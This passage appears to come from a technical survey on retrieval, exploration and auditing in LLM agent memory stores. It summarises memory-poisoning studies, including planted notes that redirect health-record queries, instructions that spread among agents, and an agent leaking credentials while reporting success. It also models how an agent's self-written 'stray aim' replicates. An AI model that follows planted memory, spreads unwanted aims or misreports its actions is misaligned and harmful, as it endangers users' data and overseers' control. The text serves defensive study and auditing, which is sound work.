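A harness can also choose every entry by a weighted draw, so that it tries promising entries more often than poor ones. With a softmax at T = 0.05, a single draw from the six entries picks A1 38% of the time, B 11% and D 0.5%. Most of the exploration goes to entries near the top, where a wrong score is most likely to matter.

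An access boost can undo this. If the harness has retrieved A1 ten times and added 0.05 to its score each time, D's chance falls to about 1 in 1.8 million. A floor on each entry's chance prevents this. For example, if the harness picks uniformly at random in 5% of draws, D's chance can't fall below 0.8%. A floor also gives every entry the minimum chance of retrieval that the convergence proof for Memory Worth requires.

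### Sampling by uncertainty

Softmax treats a low score the same way whether it rests on one trial or a hundred. Thompson sampling takes the difference into account. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, use it in a system called U-Mem, which describes the usefulness of each entry by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For every query, the harness draws a random value u from each entry's distribution and ranks the entries by

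(1 − λ) · relevance + λ · u

For example, suppose an established entry has μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.05, and an equally relevant new one has μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.30. Ranking by the means alone would always put the established entry first, but ranking by sampled values will put the new one first in about 26% of queries, because its wide distribution sometimes produces a high value.

After a task, U-Mem updates the entries it used, based on the result with memory minus the result of the same task without it. An entry therefore gets no credit for an easy task that would have succeeded anyway. If the new entry brings no improvement in ten uses, and the noise in each result has a standard deviation of 0.5, its μ falls to 0.02 and its σ to 0.14. Its chance of outranking the established entry is then about 3%. U-Mem explores less as evidence accumulates, but every comparison requires running the task twice.

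A new entry takes its starting values from its nearest neighbours in the store, with extra variance added to make sure the harness tries it. Those values are a sensible guess when the agent has just learned a variant of a useful trick, but a reworded copy of a dominant entry also starts with the original's high estimate.

U-Mem raised a small model's HotpotQA score by 14.6 points. This gain comes from the whole system, which also gets correct solutions from stronger models when the agent fails, so it doesn't measure the effect of Thompson sampling alone.

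Other systems explore different retrieval methods rather than different entries. *AEL* (2026) uses Thompson sampling to choose among five initial policies, from no retrieval to very extensive retrieval. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) chooses among operations such as retrieving, searching again and forgetting. It tries every operation once in each situation before favouring any. With so few options, the agent can learn which is best in far fewer tasks, but it won't find out which entries it has underrated.

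### A bonus for rarely retrieved entries

Upper-confidence bonuses achieve something similar without a random draw. The harness adds a bonus to each entry's score that is large when it has little evidence about the entry and shrinks with every retrieval. In MEMOIR, the system that Anand and colleagues built, the bonus is

b = 0.05 · √( ln(1 + t) / (1 + n) )

where t is the number of queries so far and n is the entry's access count. At query 1,000, an entry that the harness has never retrieved gets 0.131, and one that it has retrieved 99 times gets 0.013.

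Suppose that at query 1,000 the harness has retrieved A1, A2 and A3 99 times each and the useful notes never, and that it uses no access boost:

| Entry | Relevance | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.76 | 0.131 | 0.891 |
| A1 | 0.82 | 0.013 | 0.833 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.131 | 0.831 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.813 |
| A3 | 0.79 | 0.013 | 0.803 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.131 | 0.731 |

The harness now retrieves B, A1 and C. If the same request keeps coming, C drops out after one trial and B after nine, unless the results have raised their scores by then. D gets no trial, because its bonus grows with the logarithm of t and would take nearly 1.9 million queries to lift it into the top three. With a bonus of this size, only entries near the cutoff get tested.

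MEMOIR applies the bonus only to candidates found by its embedding or keyword search, so the bonus can't help an entry that both searches miss. When the system merges entries, the merged entry inherits the highest access count among them. Otherwise, an idea could get the bonus for new entries again each time the system rewrote it.

The bonus has to compete with the credit that entries earn from use. After each answer, MEMOIR raises the importance of every retrieved entry by

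0.30 · (share of the entry's words that appear in the answer) / (rank + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Importance never falls, and at its maximum it doubles the part of the score that comes from embedding similarity. An entry with a similarity of 0.80 and full importance would score at least 1.60 on that part. An untested entry with a similarity of 0.90 could reach only about 1.1, even with the bonus. The bonus can therefore decide between entries with similar credit, but it can't overcome a large lead.

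Anand and colleagues tested the parts on 1,905 LoCoMo questions. The baseline, with neither credit nor a bonus, retrieved 58.82% of the labelled evidence in its top five entries.

| Added to the baseline | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credit alone | 0.42 | −0.12 to 0.96 |
| Credit and bonus | 1.13 | 0.21 to 2.05 |
| Credit and bonus, with a confidence check | 1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 |
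| Credit and bonus, using the correct answers | 1.84 | 0.52 to 3.16 |

The confidence check gives credit only when the model assigned its own answer an average probability of at least 0.80 per token. The last row shows the result with perfect feedback, which a deployed agent doesn't have. On questions that combine several facts, the gain with the confidence check was 7.17 points.

Credit alone did not produce a statistically significant gain, while credit and the bonus together did. This doesn't establish that the bonus helped, because the two results are 0.71 points apart, their intervals overlap heavily, and the researchers did not test the difference directly. They also did not test the bonus without credit. Each of the ten stores handled only about 190 questions, which is a short history for lock-in to develop. The full system beat plain cosine similarity by 11.92 points, but most of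 that gain came from other parts, such as keyword matching.

### A much larger bonus

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, use a similar formula with a much stronger effect. Their agent writes a short lesson after each attempt at a task and retrieves lessons by

α · relevance + (1 − α) · ( u + √( ln N / n ) )

Here u is a running average of how well tasks went when the harness retrieved the lesson, N is the total number of retrievals from the store, and n is the number of retrievals of that lesson, with a minimum of 1. The harness first discards lessons with a relevance below 0.4.

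With α = 0.5 and N = 1,000, the bonus adds 1.31 to the score of a lesson retrieved once and 0.13 to that of a lesson retrieved 100 times. Relevance and usefulness together can't make up this difference of 1.18, because after weighting, two lessons can differ by at most 0.30 in relevance and 0.50 in usefulness. A barely tested lesson therefore always outranks a heavily used one, as long as it passes the relevance threshold. In MEMOIR the bonus mostly decides between candidates with similar scores, but here it makes the harness try every lesson that is roughly on topic.

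With the bonus, the harness retrieved most lessons about five times, whereas with similarity alone it concentrated on a small group and retrieved many of those lessons more than 15 times.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. They trained the model by reinforcement learning and gave it lessons in half of its attempts. The results are averages over three runs:

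| Retrieval of lessons | Success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 2.7 |
| By similarity | 70.1% | 5.5 |
| By similarity and usefulness | 69.5% | 8.7 |
| By similarity and usefulness, with the bonus | 78.6% | 1.6 |

Without exploration, the lessons made the agent worse on average, and adding a usefulness score did not help. Credit alone also did little in MEMOIR. With the exploration bonus, the success rate was about nine points higher than without it and varied much less between runs, although three runs are few given how widely the other results varied.

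The lessons in this experiment also shaped the training of the model's weights, so the bonus may have helped mainly by making the training more varied. When the researchers switched off retrieval in a finished agent, which they had trained with an additional reward for partial progress, its success rate fell only from 78.9% to 76.8%. An agent whose weights stay fixed can't absorb lessons this way, so it may gain less from the bonus.

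### Entries that always appear together

Trying neglected entries doesn't help Memory Worth tell apart two entries that the harness always retrieves together. *When to Forget* tested how often the harness has to separate such a pair before their scores show which one is useful. One entry had a true usefulness of 0.90, and the other had 0.05. The harness retrieved the useful entry alone in a fixed fraction of the 10,000 simulated episodes.

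When the harness never separated the two entries, both ended with a Memory Worth of about 0.49. When it separated them in 10% of episodes, the scores were 0.496 and 0.490. A meaningful gap appeared only when it separated them in about 30% of episodes. That threshold depends on the simulation's settings, including how much the entries differ and how long the simulation runs.

The paper's test with real sentences had the same problem. A note on reversing Python lists and a general note on list methods both ended at 0.77 after 3,000 episodes, although only the first helped with the task. Their embeddings were so similar that the same queries retrieved both.

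Adding a random entry to the context hardly helps here, because the pair still appears together alongside the third entry. An exploration bonus doesn't help either, since two entries with the same access count get the same bonus. To separate them, the harness has to leave one out. If it retrieves three entries and drops one at random, it removes a given companion in a third of queries, which would have been enough in the simulation. If it retrieves eight, it has to drop three to remove a given companion in more than 30% of queries, a loss few designers would accept in live work.

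### What exploration costs

The most obvious drawback is the space that random entries take up. If one of three retrieval slots goes to a random entry, a third of the retrieved context will usually be irrelevant. The AgentMemRec experiments with random messages showed that how much this matters depends on the model. Losing an entry that the task needs is much worse, so it is safer to add a slot for exploration than to take one from the top-ranked entries.

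The UpliftMem experiments included the extreme case, in which every retrieved entry was random. The table gives success rates for two models on WebShop and on the familiar tasks of ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores:

| Retrieval | ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | WebShop, Qwen3-4B | WebShop, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 43.1% | 57.1% | 38.0% | 41.6% |
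| Random | 47.1% | 65.0% | 39.2% | 29.8% |
| Embedding similarity | 50.0% | 67.1% | 34.8% | 38.6% |
| UpliftMem | 76.9% | 81.4% | 45.6% | 44.0% |

Random entries worked nearly as well as similar ones on the household tasks, probably because many of the stored experiences applied to more than one chore. In the shop, they lowered the larger model's score by almost 12 points compared with having no memory. The harm from exploration therefore varies widely between settings, and a designer should measure it before choosing how much to explore.

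Random retrieval also makes an agent less predictable. The same request can produce different work on different days, and a developer who tries to reproduce a mistake may get a different context. Recording the random seed and the retrieved entries with each task lets the developer recreate the context, but the agent's work can still vary from day to day. Upper-confidence bonuses involve no chance, so a developer can reconstruct the ranking from the access counts and the query number.

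The most serious drawback of exploration is that it can retrieve entries that deserve their low scores, such as an outdated command that deletes the wrong files or a stray aim that had dropped out of use. The user whose task serves as the trial then bears the consequences. Exploration can also give useless entries undeserved credit, as in the RoMeRL test. A harness can limit the damage by exploring only in tasks whose effects are easy to reverse and by excluding entries that a reviewer has rejected.

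### Exploring on past tasks

The harness can avoid much of this risk by testing entries offline, repeating old tasks in a copy of the environment. It can choose a past task that suits a neglected entry, run it with and without the entry, and compare the results. Nobody is waiting for the answer, and a failure does no harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the general approach as using an agent's idle time to improve its memory from past interactions.

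Replay takes more computing than including a random entry in a live task, because the agent has to do the live task anyway. But replay wastes fewer trials, because the harness can test each entry on a task where it might matter. At 50 entries a night, it would test a store of 1,000 in 20 days. The harness can also take entries that always appear together and test them separately as often as needed.

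*COUNTERMEM* (2026) separates exploration from use. The agent first builds up its records. The records then stay fixed while a small model, the selector, is trained to choose among them or skip them. It makes 2,000 such decisions on training tasks and learns from the success and cost of each. The selector no longer changes during the final tests, which use tasks that appeared in neither stage.

UpliftMem also confines its trials, called probes, to training, and it chooses them carefully. A probe is worth running only if its result could change which set of entries the harness prefers. Let μ be the predicted difference in usefulness between two sets, and s the standard deviation of the change that the probe is expected to make to that prediction. The value of the probe is

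s · ( φ(z) − z · Φ(−z) ), with z = |μ| / s

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. With s = 0.2, a probe is worth 0.080 if the two sets look equally good, but only 0.0017 if one is ahead by 0.4. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, but in the second the probe is unlikely to change the decision.

Liang and colleagues compared this rule with the same number of random probes on MemSyco-Bench, which tests, among other things, whether an agent relies on its memory at the right times. Exploration worked much better when the rule chose the probes. Averaged over five memory stores, the accuracy of decisions about when to rely on memory was 66.5% with chosen probes and 55.9% with random ones for Qwen3-4B, and 68.8% and 54.9% for Qwen3-8B.

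Replay is only possible if the harness keeps enough of each task to run it again. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, stores the prompt, the state of the code, the tool outputs, every memory read and write, and the outcome. Its maintenance process can't overwrite or delete these records. Some tasks, such as a negotiation by email, still can't be repeated faithfully, and old tasks may differ from future ones. Replays, like test queries, should leave the access counts unchanged.

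When a task can't be rerun, its log may still help. *ReplayLens* (2026) mentions a family of methods that estimate from logs how well a different policy would have done, often by importance weighting. Each logged result counts in proportion to

chance of the choice under the new rule / chance of the choice under the old rule

If the harness retrieved D with a probability of 2% and a proposed rule would do so with a probability of 20%, each logged result with D is weighted by ten. These estimates are noisy when a few results have most of the total weight. They also require the harness to log the probability of each choice, which is easy if it explores at random. Under strict top-k retrieval, a neglected entry has zero probability of being retrieved, so the ratio is undefined and the log can't be used to estimate the entry's effect.

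## Auditing retrieval records

An audit is meant to catch entries that the agent retrieves too often, as well as the neglected ones that exploration can reveal. At regular intervals, a reviewer compares the retrieval log with what the agent's tasks required, reads the entries that stand out, and tests whether they change what the agent does.

### What the harness has to log

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, found that research on auditing is sparse and mostly shallow. It warns that if a system doesn't record where its entries came from, an auditor can only guess afterwards which one caused an action. The harness therefore has to log the following for every task:

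| Record | Use in the audit |
|---|---|
| The user's request and the agent's own searches | Shows whether the agent's wording brings an entry up |
| The top 50 or so candidates, with each part of their scores | Lets the auditor recompute the ranking without the access boost |
| The selected entries, as the model received them | Shows what could have influenced the agent |
| Each entry's origin, and the entries in the context when the agent wrote it | Traces copies back to their source |
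| The agent's actions, the outcome, and who judged it | Separates independent verdicts from the agent's own |

The exact text a model received matters because it may be a whole entry, a shortened one or only a search preview. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) presents MemUse, a tool that records each request as it reaches the model. If the harness inserts the same entries before every model call, MemUse counts the repeats as one delivery as long as an earlier copy is still visible. Without such a rule, a 40-step task could add 40 retrievals to an entry's count.

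### Comparing the log with relevance alone

The auditor groups the entries by meaning and counts how often each cluster was retrieved, then does the same by origin. For the baseline, the harness ranks the entries for the same queries by relevance alone. It can usually do this from the logged candidates. Otherwise, it has to rerun the queries on a copy of the store, leaving out entries that did not exist when each query first ran.

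Since both rankings use the same queries, a busy month on one project raises a cluster's share in both. A test command that a coding agent needs every day will be retrieved often under either ranking, so the comparison won't flag it.

The comparison also misses entries that dominate through relevance. In the six-entry example, the stray aim fills every place in the baseline too, so the gap is zero. The list for the reader should therefore include:

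- clusters whose share is well above the baseline
- the largest clusters, whatever their baseline
- goals and standing instructions that the agent wrote itself, even if the harness rarely retrieves them
- a small random sample, to check what the other rules miss

The auditor needs to see each entry's text, its origin, and a few of the tasks it was retrieved for. "Give this topic more room" may be a sensible instruction if it came from the head of the team, but not if the agent inferred it from one outline.

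### How large a gap to take seriously

Suppose the log contains 400 retrievals and the baseline gives a cluster 5% of them. The standard error, which measures how much the share would vary by chance, is

√(0.05 · 0.95 / 400) = 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. An observed share of 10% is 4.6 standard errors above the baseline, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

However, this calculation treats the retrievals as independent. If the harness retrieves three entries per task, 400 retrievals come from only about 133 tasks. In the worst case, the cluster's entries always appear together and fill all three places. There are then only 133 independent observations, the standard error is 1.9 points, and 10% is 2.6 standard errors above the baseline.

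Auditing small clusters requires a longer log. A cluster with a baseline of 0.5% would get two of the 400 retrievals on average, but it has a 5% chance of getting five or more. In a store with 200 such clusters, about ten would do so by chance.

### Retrieved entries and used entries

A high count shows that the harness keeps putting an entry in front of the model, but the model may not use it. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, measured retrieval and use separately. They had GPT-5-mini answer 1,540 LoCoMo questions under each of nine combinations of three ways to store conversations and three ways to retrieve them. A language model then sorted the wrong answers. A retrieval failure meant that the context lacked the necessary information, because the harness hadn't retrieved it or the store hadn't kept it in enough detail. A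 utilisation failure meant that the answer was wrong even though the context held at least one relevant entry.

Retrieval failures affected 11–46% of all questions, depending on the combination, while utilisation failures affected only 4–8%. Most losses in question answering therefore occur during retrieval, before the model reads the records.

Agents that carry out tasks leave much more of their memory unused. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as refunding an agreed amount that had been set in one session and changed in a later one. With embedding retrieval, the latest value was in the context 55 times, and the agent acted on it 30 times. The harness often retrieved the old value alongside the new one, which may explain some of the failures.

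Xu and colleagues applied MemUse to 8,000 runs of a coding agent with three memory systems. A judging model assessed whether each entry was relevant, whether the agent could already see the same information, and whether a later action used something specific to the entry. On average, 71.5–98.6% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant, depending on the system and its settings. The agent didn't use 51–80% of the relevant ones. It acted on 714 entries, of which 421 helped and 16 did harm. The judge couldn't determine the effect of another 213.

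An auditor should record use alongside retrieval. A cluster that the agent never acts on mostly wastes space, while one that the harness retrieves only twice a month may deserve a close reading if the agent follows it both times. The auditor has to check the whole task, because in 52% of cases in the MemUse study, the agent first acted on an entry at a later step than the one where the entry arrived.

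### Removing an entry and replaying the task

*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that if a harness retrieves the same number of entries every time, even a complete log of retrievals and outcomes can't determine how much an entry contributes. For example, if the harness always retrieves two entries, the predicted result of every logged task would be the same if every entry were worth 5 points more and the agent's success without memory were 10 points lower. At best, the log can show differences in value between entries. Behnam checked 55 configurations of fourteen memory benchmarks, and none of their logs determined the value of any entry.

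Varying the number of entries and favouring relevant ones that had rarely been retrieved raised the share of entries with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7% on HotpotQA. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on HotpotQA and rose by 2.7 points on LoCoMo.

For a suspicious entry, a direct test is simpler:

1. The auditor picks past tasks in which the harness retrieved the entry, and a few in which it didn't.
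2. The harness restores the store, files and tools to their earlier state in an isolated copy.
3. The agent repeats each task several times with its memory unchanged, to show how much its work varies anyway.
4. The agent repeats the tasks without the entry or any of its near-copies.
5. The auditor compares the answers, tool calls, searches and new notes from the two sets of runs.

In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) replace the removed entry with the next-ranked one to keep the context the same size. The test therefore compares the removed entry with its replacement. To test a neglected entry, the harness has to add it to the context instead of removing it.

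Removing all the near-copies is essential. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, found that an unchanged answer after a deletion usually meant that the store held the same information elsewhere. They also calculated how many repetitions a test of one entry needs:

n = 3.29² · ε(1 − ε) / δ²

where ε is the judge's error rate and δ is the change that the removal causes. With an error rate of 5% and a change of 3.9 points, which they estimated for ordinary questions, n is about 340. They avoided this by writing questions that depended on one passage, and removing the passage made 98.7% of the answers wrong.

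An auditor can also write tasks that would make the suspected influence obvious, such as a neutral request for a project outline. If the research assistant gives the unwanted topic its own section in 16 of 20 runs with the cluster and 4 of 20 without it, the auditor doesn't need more runs.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a removal test of this kind on agents in a simulated world of blocks. One agent had learned to make extra blocks by throwing a rock hard enough to shatter things. The researchers erased every mention of the technique from its memory files and ran it for five one-hour sessions on each of four goals. It then built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other three goals didn't change.

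### Why actions matter as well as answers

An agent can misbehave and still give a final answer that looks fine. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memories, followed one of them and leaked the user's credentials while reporting a successful booking. Only neutralising that memory prevented the leak.

Success rates can also hide a memory's influence on an agent. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave five models plausible but wrong memories on 77 web-browsing tasks and compared each run with one that had no memory. The models followed the wrong advice at the first step in 63–72% of tasks. On the tasks where the stronger Qwen3.5-27B followed it, its success rate fell from 49.0% to 23.5%. For the small model Gemma-4-E4B, the rate fell only from 23.4% to 21.3%, because it failed most of these tasks even without the memory.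 An auditor who looked only at success would have almost completely missed the effect on the smaller model.

But a single changed action is weak evidence, because any edit to the context can alter what a model does next. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) uses controls to address this problem in robots. When the researchers replaced a robot's history with a reconstruction of the same history, the robot still succeeded in 95 of 96 runs across two systems. When they used a history with the opposite target, the robots went for that target. An auditor can similarly replace the suspected entry with an unrelated one of the same length, then restore the original to see whether the behaviour returns.

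### Checks that need no retrieval log

A new entry has no record to audit, but its embedding may already show that it will be hard to find. *With Argus Eyes* measures this with a Retrieval Probability Score, the share of relevant queries for which an item ranks in the top k. The researchers used Wikipedia topics as items and linked topics as queries, and ranked each item against 799 unrelated topics. Contriever, a standard embedding model, put an item in the top 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% for random ranking.

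They then trained small models to predict the score from an item's embedding alone. Across eight retrieval systems, predicted and measured scores correlated at 0.64 to 0.78. Their method, ARGUS, flags each item with a predicted score below 0.3 and indexes an extra version of its text with background information added. This raised a standard measure of ranking quality by 4.5 points on average.

An agent's harness could run such a check whenever it stores a memory entry and, if the score is low, add a line saying when the entry applies. This would be most useful for rarely needed warnings. The predictor has to be trained separately for each embedding model, though, and nobody has shown that it works as well on an agent's short notes as on encyclopedia topics.

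Another check compares the memory with the records it came from. The framework in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, called SSGM, keeps an append-only ledger of raw observations beside the memory that the agent can rewrite. It defines drift as

1 − cos(E(memory), E(ledger))

where E is a fixed embedding model. Drift can build up when an agent keeps summarising its own summaries. In the paper's example, "I like mild spicy food" ends up as "loves very spicy food".

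The framework periodically corrects the memory against the ledger. If each update adds an error of at most 0.001, the drift after 1,000 updates could reach 1.0. With a correction every 50 updates, the drift stays below 0.05 plus whatever error the correction leaves. This bound assumes the corrections work. The paper proposes experiments to test the framework but doesn't run them.

A single drift figure for the whole store would barely change if one entry in a thousand were bad, so an auditor should compare each entry with its own sources. An unwanted entry can still pass this check. For example, if the ledger contains the agent's own suggestion to favour a topic, an accurate note of that suggestion has no drift.

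### Responses and their side effects

| Response | Benefit | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reset access counts | Removes the access boost | An exploration bonus may treat the entry as new |
| Merge duplicates | Frees places in the context | Details and corrections may disappear |
| Shorten lifetimes | Limits how long the entry can dominate | Rarely needed entries of the same kind expire too |
| Quarantine | Keeps the entry out of the context but available for tests | Tasks that need it may fail in the meantime |

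Resetting an entry's access count can raise its score instead of lowering it. With MEMOIR's exploration bonus at query 1,000, changing A1's access count from 99 to 0 raises its score from 0.833 to 0.951. The auditor should therefore withhold the bonus from entries that have just been reset. Shorter lifetimes should run from the date of creation, so that retrieval can't renew them.

Quarantine is the safest first response to a serious suspicion because the auditor can undo it. But removing one entry may leave its content elsewhere. In a test on LoCoMo conversations, *Forget the Lineage* (2026) counted 967 memories that a model had written from 2,795 messages, and later memories can draw on earlier ones. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) found that deleting a source record can leave traces in the entries derived from it. A harness can remove those traces if it has tracked where the entries came from.

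Tracking origins isn't always enough. *MemCut* (2026) tested a clean-up that also removed entries related to a deleted fact, but 48–86% of the facts could still be recovered from what remained. The figure was about 60% even in a system that stored only raw messages, so summaries were not the only cause. After a quarantine, the auditor should repeat the replay test to check that the behaviour has gone.

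### What audits cost

The log holds a copy of much of what users told the agent, and deleting a memory may not remove the copy in the log. The deletion method in *LEDGER* (2026), a memory design for agents, doesn't reach earlier snapshots, cached responses or run logs. *Forget the Lineage* reports that version 2.2.1 of the mem0 software writes the text of a deleted memory into its history table. An operator can limit the exposure by deleting full records after a month or two and keeping only counts, but then can't replay older tasks.

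Reviewers will spend most of their time on false alarms. Suppose two of a store's 200 clusters are entrenched, and the audit flags both along with 5% of the rest. The reviewer then has about twelve clusters to check, ten of them harmless, which takes two hours at ten minutes each. Reviewers can save time at the next audit by marking harmless clusters as approved, as long as the approval lapses if the text changes or after a fixed period. Replays also take extra computing. In the system that Jia and colleagues built, one removal test per question roughly doubled the computing needed for testing.

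Audits also detect problems late. An agent that handles 20 tasks a day and retrieves three entries for each needs about a week to log 400 retrievals. With monthly audits, an unwanted entry could influence up to 600 tasks before anyone reads it. A single retrieval can cause serious harm, as in the airline example, and auditors who rely on retrieval counts won't notice an entry after one use.

### Evidence from deployed agents

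No study in this literature has tested whether periodic audits of retrieval concentration reduce lock-in or find stray aims in a deployed agent. Users can rarely run such an audit themselves. According to *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions, users who can view a system's memory store see its current contents but not what the system has discarded or reinforced.

The closest evidence comes from *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which builds an audit into a coding tool. After each turn, a separate model call checks every entry in the context and reports whether the agent violated it, it shaped the work, or it had no visible effect. In an experiment with 132 people, those using MemoSync completed their programming tasks significantly better than those using automatic memory or plain instruction files. They took many more steps to check and correct the memory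 but did not report a higher workload. Nine developers used the tool on their own projects for a week and fitted the checks into their normal work.

This suggests that people will review an agent's memory if the tool makes it easy. It doesn't show how much the audit helped, because MemoSync's users also approved new entries and chose which ones to load. The tool checks how the agent used its entries in one turn, so it would not reveal that the same few had dominated for months. To test whether an audit can detect that, a designer could plant some harmless but unwanted entries in a copy of the store, rerun several weeks of past tasks, and count how many of the planted entries the audit finds.

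## What the countermeasures do to a stray aim

Spreading retrieval over more entries may not keep an unwanted aim from taking hold, even though an aim that the harness rarely retrieves has little effect on an agent's work. The countermeasures act on entries, and an agent that reads about an aim may write about it again. The aim lasts if the agent adds copies faster than the old ones drop out of use.

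### A simple model

Suppose the harness retrieves an entry with a stray aim n times before the entry expires or stops ranking, and each retrieval has a chance p of leading the agent to write a new entry with the same aim. On average, each entry then produces

R = n · p

new ones. The aim spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With p = 5%, 40 retrievals give R = 2.0 (growth), and 15 give R = 0.75 (dying out). These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured p for a stray aim.

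Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases, and researchers have begun to apply it to agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models how a harmful state passes between sessions through the text they share. Whether it spreads depends on how many sessions each one hands work to, and on how quickly sessions recover or are contained. The paper's experiments measured how often agents carried out harmful actions after exposure, which is only part of the model's input.

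An aim can do a lot of damage even if R is below 1. At R = 0.75, one entry leads to 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 entries on average, including itself, and the harness retrieves them 60 times in all. Even at R = 2.0, the aim has a 19% chance of dying out because the first few entries happen to leave no copies.

The average can also hide a few entries that do most of the spreading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R for harmful content that agents passed to one another. Of the agents affected early enough to have time to spread it, 43% passed it to nobody, while the top 20% caused 62% of the spread. Something similar could happen in a memory store. If nine stray entries get 5 retrievals each and a tenth gets 105, the average of 15 gives an R of 0.75, but the tenth entry's own R is 5.25. A broadly worded aim that matches many requests is therefore the most likely to spread.

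A low R for each entry doesn't prove that an aim is losing influence, because copies of the aim also compete with each other for retrieval. Suppose 20 requests a month match the aim and each entry lasts two months, so a single entry is retrieved 40 times. If the harness retrieves three entries per request, a second and a third copy are also retrieved 40 times each, but any further copies have to share the 120 retrievals available over two months. At six copies, each is retrieved 20 times, R falls to 1, and the number of copies levels off, but by then the aim fills all three places in every matching request.

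### How each countermeasure changes n and p

**Diverse selection** lowers n for the copies but not for the aim's most relevant entry. If MMR limits the aim to one place per context, the copies share 40 places instead of 120, and their number levels off at two instead of six. But the aim still appears in the context for all 20 requests each month.

An experiment on document search supports this. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents for each of 623 queries in two scientific collections. Each planted document repeated the query and added unrelated instructions. With a retriever that combined word matching and a simple measure of meaning, at least one planted document reached the top ten for 100% of the queries in one collection and 91% in the other. Reranking with MMR at λ = 0.7 slightly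 improved the ranking of the relevant documents but left both figures unchanged. A single planted document still reached the top ten for 100% and 89% of the queries, so removing copies would have made little difference. The study did not test whether a model would follow the instructions.

Having fewer copies in the context may lower p, however. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* compared database queries for which all the retrieved episodes were wrong with queries for which all were right. The gap in error rates was 15 percentage points with one retrieved episode and 33 with eight. (The researchers calculated this from the logs of an agent that always read four.)

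**A cap on the access boost** removes only the retrievals that an entry gained from having been retrieved before. If 25 of the 40 retrievals came from the boost, the cap leaves 15, and R falls from 2.0 to 0.75. If only 10 came from the boost, 30 remain and R is still 1.5. The closest evidence is an experiment in *Prompt Infection* (2024), where agents ranked memories by the same three terms as in *Generative Agents*. A planted instruction spread among the agents when it had an inflated importance rating, but without that rating the number of affected agents quickly fell to zero. This shows that a ranking bonus can decide whether an instruction spreads. However, the bonus came from a model's rating of the memory, not from past retrievals, so a cap on the access boost alone would not have stopped it.

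**Decay** can shorten the time in which an entry can be retrieved. At 20 retrievals a month, an entry that expires 28 days after creation is retrieved about 19 times. This gives R = 0.93, and the aim would produce 15 entries on average before dying out. With expiry after 21 days, the entry is retrieved 14 times, which gives R = 0.70 and an average of about three entries. If copies inherit the original's expiry date, the aim disappears on that date whatever R is, provided that the harness recognises the copies. If every retrieval resets the clock instead, an entry that matches 20 requests a month never expires, and n has no limit.

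**Exploration** has the smallest effect on a dominant aim. If one of three places goes to a random entry, an aim that filled all three keeps two, and R falls from 2.0 to 1.33. If the harness instead adds a fourth place for exploration, which is safer for ordinary tasks, the aim keeps all three.

**Audits** can reduce n to the retrievals that happen before a reviewer removes the cluster. Auditors could also estimate p by replaying tasks with the entry and counting how often the agent writes the aim down again, but this takes many replays. If the agent did so in 10 of 200 replays, the estimate would be 5%, give or take about 3 percentage points. With 40 retrievals, R could then be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.2, so even 200 replays would not be enough to tell whether the aim is spreading.

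Except possibly for diversity, the retrieval rules don't change p, which depends mostly on what the harness lets the agent store. If the harness stored new goals only after a user confirmed them, and this reduced p to 1%, an entry retrieved 40 times would still have an R of only 0.4.

### When a countermeasure helps the aim

A diversity rule favours whatever is unlike the entries already chosen, and sometimes that is the stray aim. Suppose A1, A2 and A3 in the six-entry example are sound notes with much the same advice, and C is the stray aim. Plain top-3 retrieval leaves C out, but MMR at λ = 0.5 retrieves it second, ahead of two of the sound notes.

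Repeated legitimate entries can protect an agent's memory against planted ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in an agent that answers questions about health records. The researchers planted notes that redirected questions about one patient to another patient's data. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 62% of tests when the memory was otherwise empty, but in only 6.67% when the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient. The legitimate entries matched the question better and kept the planted ones out of the context. A diversity rule might have let the planted ones back in, though the researchers did not test one.

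Wider retrieval is another way to spread retrievals over more entries, but in tests it made the attack succeed more often. The attack succeeded in 6% of tests when the harness retrieved three entries, 20% with five and 38% with ten. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the figures were 0%, 13% and 27%. The stores in these tests were tiny, so in a large store the extra entries retrieved might be sound ones instead.

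Exploration can revive an aim that has dropped out of use. With a large bonus for rarely retrieved entries, the harness might try each one about five times, as it did in RetroAgent. If each trial has a 5% chance of producing a new copy (p = 5%), five trials have a 23% chance of producing at least one. The agent words the copy to suit the current task, so it may rank higher than the original ever did.

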